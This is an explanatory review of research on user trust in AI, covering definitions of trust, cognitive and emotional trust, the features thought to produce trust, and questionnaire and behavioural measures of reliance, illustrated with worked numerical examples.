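# User trust in AI: what studies show about explanations, transparency, reliability and human-like design

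## What trust in AI means and which features are thought to produce it

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's willingness to depend on an AI system for something that matters to them, when the system might fail. Psychologists, engineers and researchers in human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) study it because it affects whether people follow a system's advice, hand tasks over to it or switch it off. The subject grew out of earlier research on trust between colleagues and on trust in automation, such as autopilots and factory controllers, and took most of its concepts from that research.

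People can trust a machine too much or too little. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. Similarly, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Designers therefore need to know more than how to raise trust, since doing so would have helped in the paper mills but been dangerous on the ship.

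### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from a management research paper, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do a particular thing that matters to the person trusting them, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, so someone needs this kind of trust when asking a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, but hardly needs it when asking for a limerick.

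The definition distinguishes trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts, because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, so nobody brings him any.

Trustworthiness is a quality of the party being trusted. Mayer and colleagues split it into ability (skill in some domain), benevolence (wanting to do the trusting person good, profit aside) and integrity (holding to principles that the trusting person accepts). A party can have some of these qualities without the others. A would-be mentor may be able and honest but have no particular attachment to the junior colleague, who would then be unwise to confess a mistake. Ability is also specific to a task, so a route planner that handles motorways well may be useless on farm tracks. Their model concerns how trustworthy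 the other party seems, and users can be wrong about whether an AI system deserves trust for a given task.

Reliance is the behaviour of accepting a system's advice or delegating to it, whatever the user feels. Lee and See place trust in the middle of a chain in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent action, as when an operator trusts a machine but has no time to engage it, or finds that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, describe a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route at rush hour but takes her usual road anyway. People also rely on systems they distrust, as when a clerk uses software because her employer requires it.

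Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness, which is a kind of intention, whereas Lee and See define it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Wisniewski and colleagues reconcile the two definitions by proposing that a person forms an opinion of how trustworthy the system is (Lee and See's trust), then weighs it against the risks of doing without the system, which determines their willingness to depend on it (Mayer's trust). According to *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, a review of experimental methods, researchers often do not say which definition they mean, and this leads to overclaimed findings and studies that are hard to compare.

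A more serious difficulty is that Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition to a party whom the truster perceives "to act and react with volition", which may exclude machines. Lee and See grant that automation has no intentions of its own, but argue that it embodies those of its designers and that people impute motives to it as it takes on human traits such as speech. Experiments partly support this view. Benbasat and Wang (2005), in *Trust In and Adoption of Online Recommendation Agents*, found that shoppers perceived benevolence and integrity in programs that recommend products. Li, Wu and colleagues, in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, connect such results with the "computers are social actors" hypothesis, which holds that people apply social norms and stereotypes to computers, mostly without noticing. Because the definition requires only perceived volition, it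 can include trust in a machine that people treat as they would a person, whether or not that trust is justified.

### Cognitive and emotional trust

McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, built a questionnaire to distinguish two of the reasons colleagues trust one another. He surveyed 194 managers and professionals, reached through an executive business programme in southern California, about particular colleagues in other departments. The programme's members had to nominate one person they worked well with and one they worked with less well, so that the answers would not all describe friends.

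Six of the eleven statements in the questionnaire measured what McAllister called cognition-based trust, which rests on beliefs about a colleague's competence and dependability. One was, roughly, that the colleague's track record gave no reason to doubt their competence. The other five measured affect-based trust, which rests on mutual care and concern. One of these was that both people would feel a loss if a transfer separated them. Writers on AI usually call the two types cognitive trust and emotional trust.

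McAllister expected cognitive trust to come before emotional trust, because an unrequested favour looks like ingratiation until a colleague has proved dependable. But once emotional trust exists, it can last after the reasons for it are gone, because people discount lapses in advance or explain them away. If the same is true of machines, a user who has grown fond of a system may keep trusting it after it starts to fail.

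Komiak and Benbasat (2006), in *The Effects of Personalization and Familiarity on Trust and Adoption*, studied cognitive and emotional trust in online recommendation agents. Cognitive trust here means a good opinion of the agent's competence, and emotional trust means feeling comfortable with it. Customers who perceived the agent as personalised to them had more of both. When the agent was to choose for them, cognitive trust affected their intention to adopt it only through emotional trust, but when it merely helped them decide, cognitive trust also had a direct effect. These are stated intentions, which may not match what customers go on to do.

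McAllister's statements about emotional trust apply only partly to machines, because they assume a relationship that both sides care about. A shopping program does not care whether a customer leaves, so only the user's feelings of comfort, closeness and security remain. The questionnaire has also been criticized as a measure of trust between people. The website Psych Safety, in its entry on McAllister's paper, reports that Legood and colleagues (2023) advise researchers to stop using his definitions and scales for affect-based trust because these fail to capture the difference between the two bases of trust.

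The difference between cognitive and emotional trust may well be real. *Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions*, a 2024 study of trust at work, found that high cognitive trust could mostly substitute for high emotional trust when people considered relying on a colleague, but not when they considered disclosing things to one. Accepting a chatbot's tax advice and telling it about a divorce may likewise depend on different kinds of trust.

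### Five features and three forms of AI

Research on what produces trust in AI has focused on a few design features, and the usual list follows a 2020 review by Glikson and Woolley.

Transparency is how much users can see of a system's rules, logic, limits or reliability. A weather app that gives a 60 per cent chance of rain is transparent about its uncertainty without showing how it calculated the figure. An explanation goes further by describing how a system works or why it gave a particular output. For example, a bank might tell an applicant on its website that it refused their loan because of their short credit history.

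Reliability means showing the same, expected behaviour over time. A spam filter is reliable if it catches the same sort of message this week as last. Experimenters usually vary accuracy instead, which is easier to control. But a system can be consistent without being accurate, like a kitchen scale that always reads twenty grams heavy.

Tangibility means that people can perceive or touch the AI, for instance through a robot's body or a face on a screen. A robot vacuum cleaner is tangible, unlike a program that ranks search results. Lee and See quote a plant operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of its fire, until computers took over the monitoring: "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells." The operator had good reason to feel uncomfortable, because the colour of the fire gave information about the boiler, whereas a robot's pleasant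 face gives none about whether the robot is right.

Immediacy behaviours are social acts that create closeness, such as responsiveness, active listening and personalisation. A customer-service chatbot shows several of these when it acknowledges a customer's annoyance and remembers last week's order. Anthropomorphism is seeing human qualities in a system, or designing it to encourage this. A car's navigation system with a human voice and a first name encourages it, and some drivers argue with the system. The two features overlap considerably. Teaching a chatbot to apologise, for example, makes it both warmer and more human-like, so an experimenter will have trouble telling which change affected trust.

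How much these features can affect trust depends on the form the AI takes. A robot has a physical body. An on-screen agent, such as a bank's animated assistant, has a visible identity but no body. A text chatbot with a name but no face is closest to this form. Embedded AI, such as the program that orders a news feed, works inside another product, and its users may not know it is there.

The concept of trust is hard to apply to embedded AI. Mayer and colleagues use the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust, in which people recognise a risk and accept it, and confidence, in which no alternative occurs to them. Most people who scroll through a news feed have confidence in this sense, because they rely on the ranking without ever having decided to.

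### Two models of how trust forms

Much of the experimental work draws on Lee and See's model, in which trust depends on information about a system's performance (what it does and how well), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). People learn about performance from a system's reliability and about process from explanations. Warmth and human likeness seem most likely to affect trust through purpose, by making the system appear well-intentioned.

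Trust between people often starts with observed performance and later becomes something like faith. Trust in machines can develop in the reverse order, because a new user has a description of the product's purpose but no experience with it. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of faith in it.

People also process this information in different ways. They can reason about the evidence, judge by category (engineers are competent, so this engineer is), and respond emotionally. In Lee and See's account, emotion influences reasoning more than the reverse. A polite machine could mislead users who judge by category, because they may group it with other well-mannered, competent agents and expect abilities it lacks.

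The other half of the model concerns how accurate trust is. Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and what the system can do calibration. Other papers use the terms appropriate, warranted or justified trust, which Mehrotra (2024) brings together in a systematic review. Trust can match capability on average but not in particular cases, so Lee and See add two finer measures. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Specificity is whether a person trusts the right function at the right moment or trusts the whole machine equally.

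Hoff and Bashir (2015) examined why trust varies so much between people and occasions. They reviewed 127 experiments in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal, and sorted the sources of variation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's enduring tendency to trust automation. In a study of automated vehicles, Zhang summarises this layer of the model as depending on factors such as culture, age and gender. Situational trust varies with the circumstances. For example, a driver may welcome lane-keeping assistance on an empty motorway but switch it off in roadworks. Learned trust comes from what a person knows about the system, first from its reputation and then from using it. Design features mainly affect learned trust, and a half-hour experiment with a new system measures only its early stage.

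People who tend to trust automation are not necessarily gullible. In one study that Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See tentatively explain this unexpected result by suggesting that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

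### A worked example of calibration

Suppose an AI system gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are right. Anna accepts 90 pieces at random, of which 72 will be right and 18 wrong on average. Ben considers each piece and accepts 80, of which 76 are right and 4 wrong.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (90 at random) | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
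| Ben (80 by judgement) | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Many experiments use acceptance of a system's advice as a measure of trust. By that measure, Anna trusts the system more than Ben does, but her trust is much worse calibrated. She accepts wrong advice (overreliance) 18 times to Ben's 4, and rejects right advice (underreliance) 8 times to his 4. Anna correctly accepts or rejects advice 74 times, and Ben 92 times. If Anna accepted all the advice, she would be correct 80 times.

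Ben's success depends on which pieces he accepts, not just how many. Clara also accepts 80 pieces from a system that is right 80 times, but she picks them at random and ends up with 64 right and 16 wrong, and only 68 successes. Her trust matches only the system's average accuracy, while Ben's also has what Lee and See call specificity.

A new feature, such as a friendlier voice, might then make each user accept ten more pieces of advice, drawn at random from those they would have rejected. Anna accepts 8 more right pieces and 2 more wrong ones, so her successes rise from 74 to 80. Ben had rejected 4 right pieces and 16 wrong ones, so on average his extra ten contain 2 right and 8 wrong, and his successes fall from 92 to 86. A study that measured only whether the voice raised trust would record the same effect for both. To learn whether the voice helped, the researchers would need to know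 which advice was right and which advice each person accepted.

They would also need to know what each person could have done alone. Wisniewski and colleagues point out that a driver may judge her navigation system quite accurately and still follow it when she shouldn't, because she underrates her own knowledge of the roads.

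## What two decades of studies suggested by 2020

Between 1999 and 2019, engineers, psychologists and information-systems researchers studied trust in robots, shopping assistants and algorithms. In *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Glikson and Woolley (2020) brought this work together in a framework that many later researchers have used. They focused mainly on workplaces because they thought AI would succeed there only if workers trusted it.

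The reviewers searched Google Scholar and then three databases covering business, engineering and psychology. They reviewed 150 articles, according to *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a survey of the field's publications. They compared the articles by the form of the AI (robots, embedded AI, or on-screen agents, which they call virtual AI), the features studied, and whether the resulting trust was cognitive or emotional.

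Their review is narrative, so they describe which way the findings point without combining them statistically. This let them discuss a laboratory robot alongside a program that recommends cameras, even though averaging the two results would not make sense. But a narrative review cannot show how large an effect is or whether explanations matter more than reliability.

### Features that affect each kind of trust

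Glikson and Woolley summarise the evidence in two tables, one on cognitive trust and one on emotional trust. The tables cover different features:

| Feature | Table on cognitive trust | Table on emotional trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tangibility | Yes | Yes |
| Immediacy behaviours | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency | Yes | No |
| Reliability | Yes | No |
| Type of task | Yes | No |
| Anthropomorphism | No | Yes |

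In the studies of cognitive trust, people mostly trusted a robot more when it was physically present, and an on-screen agent more when it had a visible character. Embedded AI has neither, so its users depend more on what its designers tell them. Explanations usually raised trust in all three forms of AI. Errors usually lowered it, and people could be especially unforgiving towards algorithms, a reaction known as algorithm aversion. Yet some people kept following robots that had plainly malfunctioned.

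It is less obvious why immediacy behaviours should affect judgements of competence. People may judge a system that tailors its replies as more competent because it seems to have understood the request. But a chatbot can remember a customer's name without being any better at answering her questions.

People judge the same design differently depending on the task. They trust AI more readily with technical work, such as analysing data, than with work that needs social or emotional intelligence. An employee might accept a program that draws up the shift rota but object to an equally accurate one that decides promotions.

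There was less evidence on emotional trust. Human likeness often made people feel closer to robots and on-screen agents, but it could also make them uneasy or lead them to expect too much. Responsive behaviour mostly helped. Researchers had rarely studied emotional trust in embedded AI, perhaps because people are less likely to grow fond of a program with no face, voice or name.

The review had almost no evidence on whether transparency and reliability affect emotional trust, so the missing rows do not mean that there is no effect. Both effects are plausible. A patient may feel calmer once a diagnostic program has explained an alarming result, and a driver whose car has braked hard for no reason may stay tense in it long after a mechanic has repaired the fault.

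The tables also record only whether a feature raised trust, not whether it helped people match their trust to the system's reliability. They cannot show, for example, whether a robot's physical presence helps people decide when to follow it.

### How trust changes with use

Glikson and Woolley also proposed that the form of an AI system affects how trust in it develops. Trust in robots tends to start low and rise as people work with them, much as it does between people, while trust in on-screen agents and embedded AI tends to start high and fall.

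*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a 2024 report on the kind of AI assistant that can converse and act for its user, repeats both patterns. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests that the decline may occur because users' first expectations do not match what the system can do. If so, the decline could be an improvement. Suppose a system gives the right advice 70 per cent of the time. One user expects it to be right 40 per cent of the time and another expects 90 per cent. Each week, both move their estimates halfway towards the true figure:

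| | At first | After one week | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wary user | 40% | 55% | 62.5% |
| Optimistic user | 90% | 80% | 75% |

As two users of the same system become better calibrated, trust rises for the one who began by expecting too little of it and falls for the one who began by expecting too much.

The same process could produce both patterns in the review even if the form of the AI has no direct effect. People may expect little of an unfamiliar robot and a lot of a computer program, then adjust to each with experience. The patterns come from comparing separate studies, which differed in their tasks, participants and software quality as well as the form of the AI. A better test would put the same software in a robot, an on-screen agent and an ordinary website, ask people beforehand how accurate they expect it to be, and follow them for several months. If trust still rose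 for the robot and fell for the website among people who started with the same expectations, the difference would be due to the form itself.

Komiak and Benbasat found that customers who were more familiar with an online recommendation agent had more cognitive and emotional trust in it, and so were more willing to adopt it. This fits poorly with a general decline in trust but does not refute it, since people who dislike an agent may stop using it and never become familiar with it. Still, the finding means that some on-screen agents keep or gain the trust of the people who continue to use them.

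### The effect of machine intelligence

The other main influence on trust in Glikson and Woolley's framework, alongside the AI's form, is machine intelligence, meaning the system's capabilities. Users cannot observe capability directly, so they judge it from what the system does and how it presents itself. An animated adviser with a human face may seem more capable than it is, then lose users' trust when it misunderstands a simple question. A more capable adviser would be better able to keep their initial trust.

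Findings from outside the laboratory complicate this account. Many Uber drivers distrusted the sophisticated algorithm they worked under and tried to outwit it. Some Facebook users were upset to learn that an algorithm had been choosing which of their friends' posts they saw.

These cases make more sense if capability is only one part of trustworthiness. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, a driver may be sure of the algorithm's ability but doubt its benevolence, because the company that wrote it profits from his work. A more capable algorithm would not reassure him, and might worry him more if it were better at getting him to accept badly paid trips. Laboratory participants rarely have such a conflict of interest with the system, so experiments may overstate how favourably people respond to capable AI.

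### Is the difference between the two kinds of trust real?

The review's best-known conclusion is that different features produce the two kinds of trust. Glikson and Woolley say that tangibility, transparency, reliability and immediacy behaviours play an important role in cognitive trust, and that anthropomorphism plays a role specifically in emotional trust. The problem is that they often had to infer which kind of trust a study had measured, and they did so partly from the features it examined, as they explain in a footnote.

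Suppose participants in twenty experiments are asked only, "How much do you trust this system?" Ten of the experiments add an explanation and ten add a human face, and both changes raise the average answer by the same amount. A reviewer assumes that explanations appeal to reason and faces to feeling, so she files the first ten under cognitive trust and the other ten under emotional trust. Her tables then seem to show that explanations affect cognitive trust and faces affect emotional trust. But that difference comes entirely from how she sorted the experiments, which provide no evidence for it because all the participants answered the same question.

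The conclusion is only partly circular, because the features were not the only basis for sorting and some studies measured one kind of trust explicitly. The circularity affects the claim that the two kinds of trust have different causes, and readers cannot tell how much of the pattern would remain without the cases where the kind of trust was inferred. It does not affect the simpler finding that a feature raised trust of some kind.

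Wang and Benbasat (2007), in *Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce*, built an online shopping adviser and tested three types of explanation in a laboratory experiment. A "how" explanation describes the reasoning behind a recommendation. A "why" explanation gives the purpose of something the adviser does, such as asking about the customer's budget. A "trade-off" explanation describes what the customer would give up to get something else, such as paying a higher price for a better lens.

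Using the "how" explanations increased customers' belief in the adviser's competence and benevolence. The "why" explanations increased belief in its benevolence, and the "trade-off" explanations increased belief in its integrity. Glikson and Woolley put all of these results under cognitive trust, which is reasonable because a shopper can conclude that an adviser is acting in her interest without feeling anything for it.

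Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, instead treated questions about benevolence as a sign of emotional trust, because seeming to care about someone helps to form a bond with them. They accept that people can also judge benevolence rationally. Under their rule, Wang and Benbasat's experiment would count as evidence that explanations increase emotional trust, and the second table would gain a row for transparency.

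Komiak and Benbasat avoided this ambiguity by measuring cognitive and emotional trust in the same customers. They found that perceived personalisation increased both. Glikson and Woolley list the study only in their table on cognitive trust, so their tables omit the effect on emotional trust. The finding is consistent with the framework, which already connects immediacy behaviours such as personalisation with both kinds of trust. It also shows that a single feature can affect judgement and feeling together, which measuring only one of them could not have shown. However, the result concerns how personalised the agent seemed, and customers who already liked the agent may have been more inclined to find it personal.

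The problem remains in later studies. Aquilino and colleagues reviewed 45 articles, published before December 2023, that measured trust in AI with questionnaires. All but two measured cognitive trust, but only 24 measured emotional trust. Nearly all the studies of very human-like systems included emotional trust in their definition or their questions, whereas most of the nine studies of decision-making assistants measured only cognitive trust.

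Aquilino and colleagues consider this appropriate, since people are more likely to form a bond with a talking assistant than with a tool. It is a sensible way to choose a questionnaire for a single study, but it prevents a fair comparison across the field, because researchers who don't ask whether a decision aid makes people comfortable can't find out whether it does. Still, about half the studies of systems with little human likeness, such as fake news detectors, measured both kinds of trust.

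An experiment to settle the question would need four versions of one system, one for each combination of having or lacking an explanation and a human-like voice. Participants would all answer the same questions about the system's competence and their own comfort with it. If the framework is right, the explanation should affect judgements of competence more than comfort, and the voice should do the reverse. If both features raised both scores by similar amounts, there would be little reason to think the two kinds of trust have different causes.

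### Limits of the evidence

Glikson and Woolley acknowledge that researchers measured trust in many different ways and relied too much on short experiments with few participants. They expect trust to develop differently over longer periods and when more is at stake. For example, a nurse who works with a robot for a year learns which of its mistakes matter and may have to answer for them, whereas a volunteer who spends twenty minutes with one loses nothing if it gives bad advice and leaves before the novelty wears off.

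Small samples also make findings less reliable. An experiment with 20 people in each of two groups has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. If the true effect is smaller, the experiment will usually miss it, and any statistically significant result will usually exaggerate it. If journals also prefer positive results, a narrative review will make the evidence look stronger and more consistent than it is.

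Long studies remained uncommon after 2020. In 13 of the 45 articles that Aquilino and colleagues examined, participants did a short task with an AI system. In nine, they imagined using one based on a written description, and in another nine they gave their views of AI in general. In the other 14, people answered questions about systems they had already used. This method captures longer experience, but it relies on memory and leaves out most people who gave up on the system.

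The framework concentrates on the machine and the task, and leaves out much about the user. Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, used its features as categories for a meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 120 studies. Yu added categories for the person, such as experience with the technology and the ability to understand its output, and for the social and organisational setting. These additions matter for design because an explanation that helps a radiologist spot a bad recommendation may be useless to a patient, and averaging results across both groups would hide that difference.

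The review also predates the AI systems that most people now use. Glikson and Woolley's search ended in 2019, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Yu left out generative AI (systems that produce text or images) because most academic discussion of it came after the data collection. A chatbot based on a language model counts as an on-screen agent in the framework, but it differs from the shopping advisers of the 2000s in ways that could change how trust develops. It can converse about almost any subject and explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Users soon found the limits of the older agents, but users of a language model may see no sign of an error unless they already know the answer or check it elsewhere.

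## How trust is measured and why the measures disagree

Researchers measure trust in AI either by asking people about it or by recording what they do with a system's advice. Asking is far more common. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on the subject use questionnaires. The two methods often give different results, partly because one measures an attitude and the other a behaviour, and partly because each has its own faults.

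### General questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), who wrote it for automated systems in general. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as the statement that the system behaves in an underhanded way. Many researchers reverse the ratings of the distrust statements and average all 12 into one score.

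Researchers usually adapt the questionnaire for AI by replacing "system" with "AI" or "chatbot". Scharowski and colleagues cite another estimate that researchers alter borrowed questionnaires in more than half of publications. Few check that the altered version still works. Even a small change can matter, because people judge the same technology differently depending on what it is called.

Hoffman and colleagues wrote a shorter questionnaire for explainable AI, systems that give reasons for their outputs. It includes statements that the tool's outputs are predictable and that the respondent is wary of the tool. In a test with a program that valued houses, the questionnaire worked well after the researchers dropped one statement. But another statement says, roughly, that the user can count on the tool to be correct all the time. Someone who knows that a tool is right 80 per cent of the time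 should disagree, and will score lower than someone who thinks it infallible. The questionnaire therefore measures how much people trust a tool without measuring how well they judge it.

In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) argue that most questionnaires measure how trustworthy a system seems, not whether people trust it. A patient may think a chatbot unreliable but still follow its advice to see a doctor, since that advice is safe even if the diagnosis is wrong. They also doubt that members of the public can tell whether a medical chatbot is underhanded. Their own questionnaire has ten statements about a single piece of health advice, such as "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice".

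Many studies measure trust with a single question, such as "How much do you trust this system?" Aquilino and colleagues excluded these studies from their review because averaging several answers reduces random error. However, *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared two established questionnaires with a single question in a scenario about sorting COVID-19 patients, and found all three equally sensitive to changes in trust. A single question may be enough to detect that trust fell after an error, but it can't show whether people came to doubt the system's competence or just felt uneasy.

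### Whether distrust is a separate attitude

Averaging trust and distrust statements makes sense only if distrust is the opposite of trust. Jian and colleagues thought it was, because ratings of the two had a correlation of about −0.95 in their data. (A correlation of −1 would mean that one could be predicted perfectly from the other.)

Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people in the United States, who each watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The system worked properly in one video and failed badly in the other. The failing chatbot said the sky was brown and that 50 was bigger than 5,000, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing.

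The correlation between trust and distrust was only −0.70. The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a model with one factor. On one common index of misfit, the two-factor model scored 0.103 and the one-factor model 0.157. The better score was still above the usual limit of 0.06, but the two-factor model met the limits on two other indices. Perrig and colleagues had earlier found the same two factors in the study of house valuations.

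Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust. Their example is a person who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references, so checks every one. This person would score high on both. On a single scale they would score in the middle, as would someone who had never used a chatbot and had no opinion of it.

The researchers acknowledge that the two factors could reflect the wording of the statements rather than two attitudes. All the distrust statements are negatively worded, and people sometimes misread negative statements or answer them carelessly, which alone can make those statements form a separate group. The researchers also found that positive emotions were more closely related to trust (0.41) than to distrust (−0.17), and took this as further evidence of two attitudes. But people who choose high numbers whatever the question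 would produce part of that pattern too. A better test would add negatively worded trust statements, such as "I am not confident in the AI". If the answers to these grouped with the answers to the other trust statements, the two factors would be more likely to reflect two attitudes.

### Scales for cognitive and emotional trust

Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, built a scale on which respondents mark a point between opposite adjectives, such as "incompetent" and "competent". This format, called a semantic differential, avoids people's tendency to agree with statements regardless of content. The researchers made 33 pairs from adjectives in older trust questionnaires, including McAllister's. They then analysed 151 people's ratings of imaginary human and AI agents, such as a study tutor or a self-driving taxi.

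The pairs formed two groups. The 18 cognitive pairs include unreliable–reliable and dishonest–honest, and the nine emotional pairs include apathetic–empathetic and ignoring–caring. The researchers dropped six pairs that did not belong clearly to either group, including malicious–benevolent, harmful–well-intentioned and insincere–sincere. In this sample, at least, the words closest to benevolence did not fit neatly under either cognitive or emotional trust, which bears on the disagreement over where benevolence belongs.

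The two groups are also strongly correlated, at 0.78, which means that they share about 60 per cent of their variation. In a second study, 44 people read two chatbots' replies to a user who said he was lonely. The researchers had written one set of replies to inspire emotional trust and the other to lack the qualities that inspire it. The first chatbot scored 0.95 points higher for emotional trust on a seven-point scale, but also 0.80 points higher for cognitive trust. Perhaps warmth influences how people judge competence, or perhaps a caring reply is the more competent answer to someone who is lonely. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations using the scale.

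In the same work's scenarios with tutors and taxis, cognitive trust predicted people's answers to a single question about trust much better than emotional trust did, with coefficients of 0.88 and 0.25. In the conversation about loneliness, the two were almost equal, at 0.55 and 0.49. The second study was small, but the difference between the studies is plausible. If it is real, two studies can ask the same question and measure different mixtures of judgement and feeling.

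### Measures of behaviour

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement rate:

*agreement rate = final decisions that match the AI's advice ÷ all decisions*

Measuring reliance by whether people's final decisions match the advice also counts people who would have made the same decision without it. In a study by Kopka and colleagues, 385 people read a description of someone's symptoms and chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and looking after the problem at home. They then saw advice from an AI system and chose again. The first choice already matched the AI's advice for 239 people, or 62 per cent, and differed from it for the other 146.

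Many researchers therefore record a decision before and after the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports the agreement rate together with the switch rate:

*switch rate = changes to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the person first disagreed with the AI*

For numerical estimates, the equivalent is the weight on advice:

*weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)*

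Suppose someone values a used car at £8,000, an AI system says £10,000, and she settles on £9,000. Her weight on advice is the £1,000 she moved divided by the £2,000 gap between her first estimate and the advice, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The measure is undefined if her first estimate equals the advice. It also doesn't depend on the car's true value. If the car is worth £7,500, the advice made her estimate worse, but her weight is still 0.5.

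Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of ratios that do take account of the right answer:

*relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right*

*relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong*

Some measures of reliance leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the AI's advice. If the person keeps that answer, researchers can't tell whether they relied on the advice or on their own judgment. If both were wrong and the person then finds the right answer, they did not rely on the advice.

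### Two users with the same agreement rate

Suppose Maya and Tom each judge whether 100 hotel reviews are genuine or fake, with help from an AI system that judges 80 of them correctly. Before seeing its advice, each person judges 60 correctly. Each person and the AI are both right on 50 reviews and both wrong on 10. Only the AI is right on another 30, and only the person is right on the remaining 10.

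Maya and Tom both keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, and each switches in 20 of the 40 cases where the AI disagrees. Maya switches to right advice 18 times and to wrong advice twice, while Tom switches to right advice 12 times and to wrong advice eight times.

| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |
| Switch rate | 50% | 50% |
| Relative AI reliance | 18/30 = 60% | 12/30 = 40% |
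| Relative self-reliance | 8/10 = 80% | 2/10 = 20% |
| Correct final answers | 76 | 64 |

The first two measures show no difference between Maya and Tom, but Maya is much better at telling good advice from bad. A user who accepts advice at random will have two ratios that add up to about 100 per cent, whatever share they accept. Accepting 70 per cent, for example, gives ratios of about 70 and 30. Maya's ratios add up to 140 per cent, which is better than chance, and Tom's add up to 60, which is worse.

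*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that people whose explanations included examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only which features had influenced the AI, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. The examples may just have made people follow more of the AI's advice, whether right or wrong, but a study that reported only relative AI reliance would make them look like a clear success.

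Combining everything into one score causes the same problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but it found no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. If a system is usually right, people who follow it more often will improve their overall score even if they are no better at judging its advice.

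Scoring well on these ratios does not guarantee the best result when the AI is much more accurate than the user. Maya got 76 answers right but would have got 80 by accepting all the advice, although her relative self-reliance would then have been zero. Relative self-reliance is also calculated from few cases when the AI is accurate. Maya's is based on ten, so giving way in two more would have lowered it from 80 to 60 per cent.

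Researchers calculate overreliance in more than one way. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found ten that used the "traditional view", which counts any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance. On this view, Maya's overreliance is 60 per cent because she ended up agreeing with 12 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, even though she had made the same mistake herself in ten of those cases. But the formula in their appendix counts only right answers that the person changed to wrong ones, and divides them by all cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. On that formula, Maya's overreliance is 2 out of 40, or 5 per cent. Readers cannot compare rates of overreliance from two studies without checking how each one calculated them.

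Measures that need a first answer also require people to work in an unusual way. In 20 of the 22 studies, people decided once before seeing the advice and again after it. Most people who consult a chatbot do not write down their own answer first, and doing so may make them think harder or cling to what they wrote.

### How closely answers match behaviour

Evidence that people's beliefs about a system don't always match their behaviour is older than modern AI. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about a computer system that offered expert advice. The information made people's confidence in the system's reliability more accurate but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

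Recent studies that measured trust through both questionnaires and behaviour in the same people found a moderate relationship at best. Among the 146 people in Kopka and colleagues' study who first disagreed with the AI about the symptoms, the correlation between trust and switching to its advice was 0.35 on the study's own questionnaire, 0.24 on the one by Jian and colleagues, and only 0.07 on a questionnaire about people's general tendency to trust technology. Kopka and colleagues conclude that a questionnaire about specific advice predicts behaviour better than a general one. This is plausible, but the margins of error for the first two correlations overlap considerably (0.20 to 0.49 and 0.09 to 0.39).

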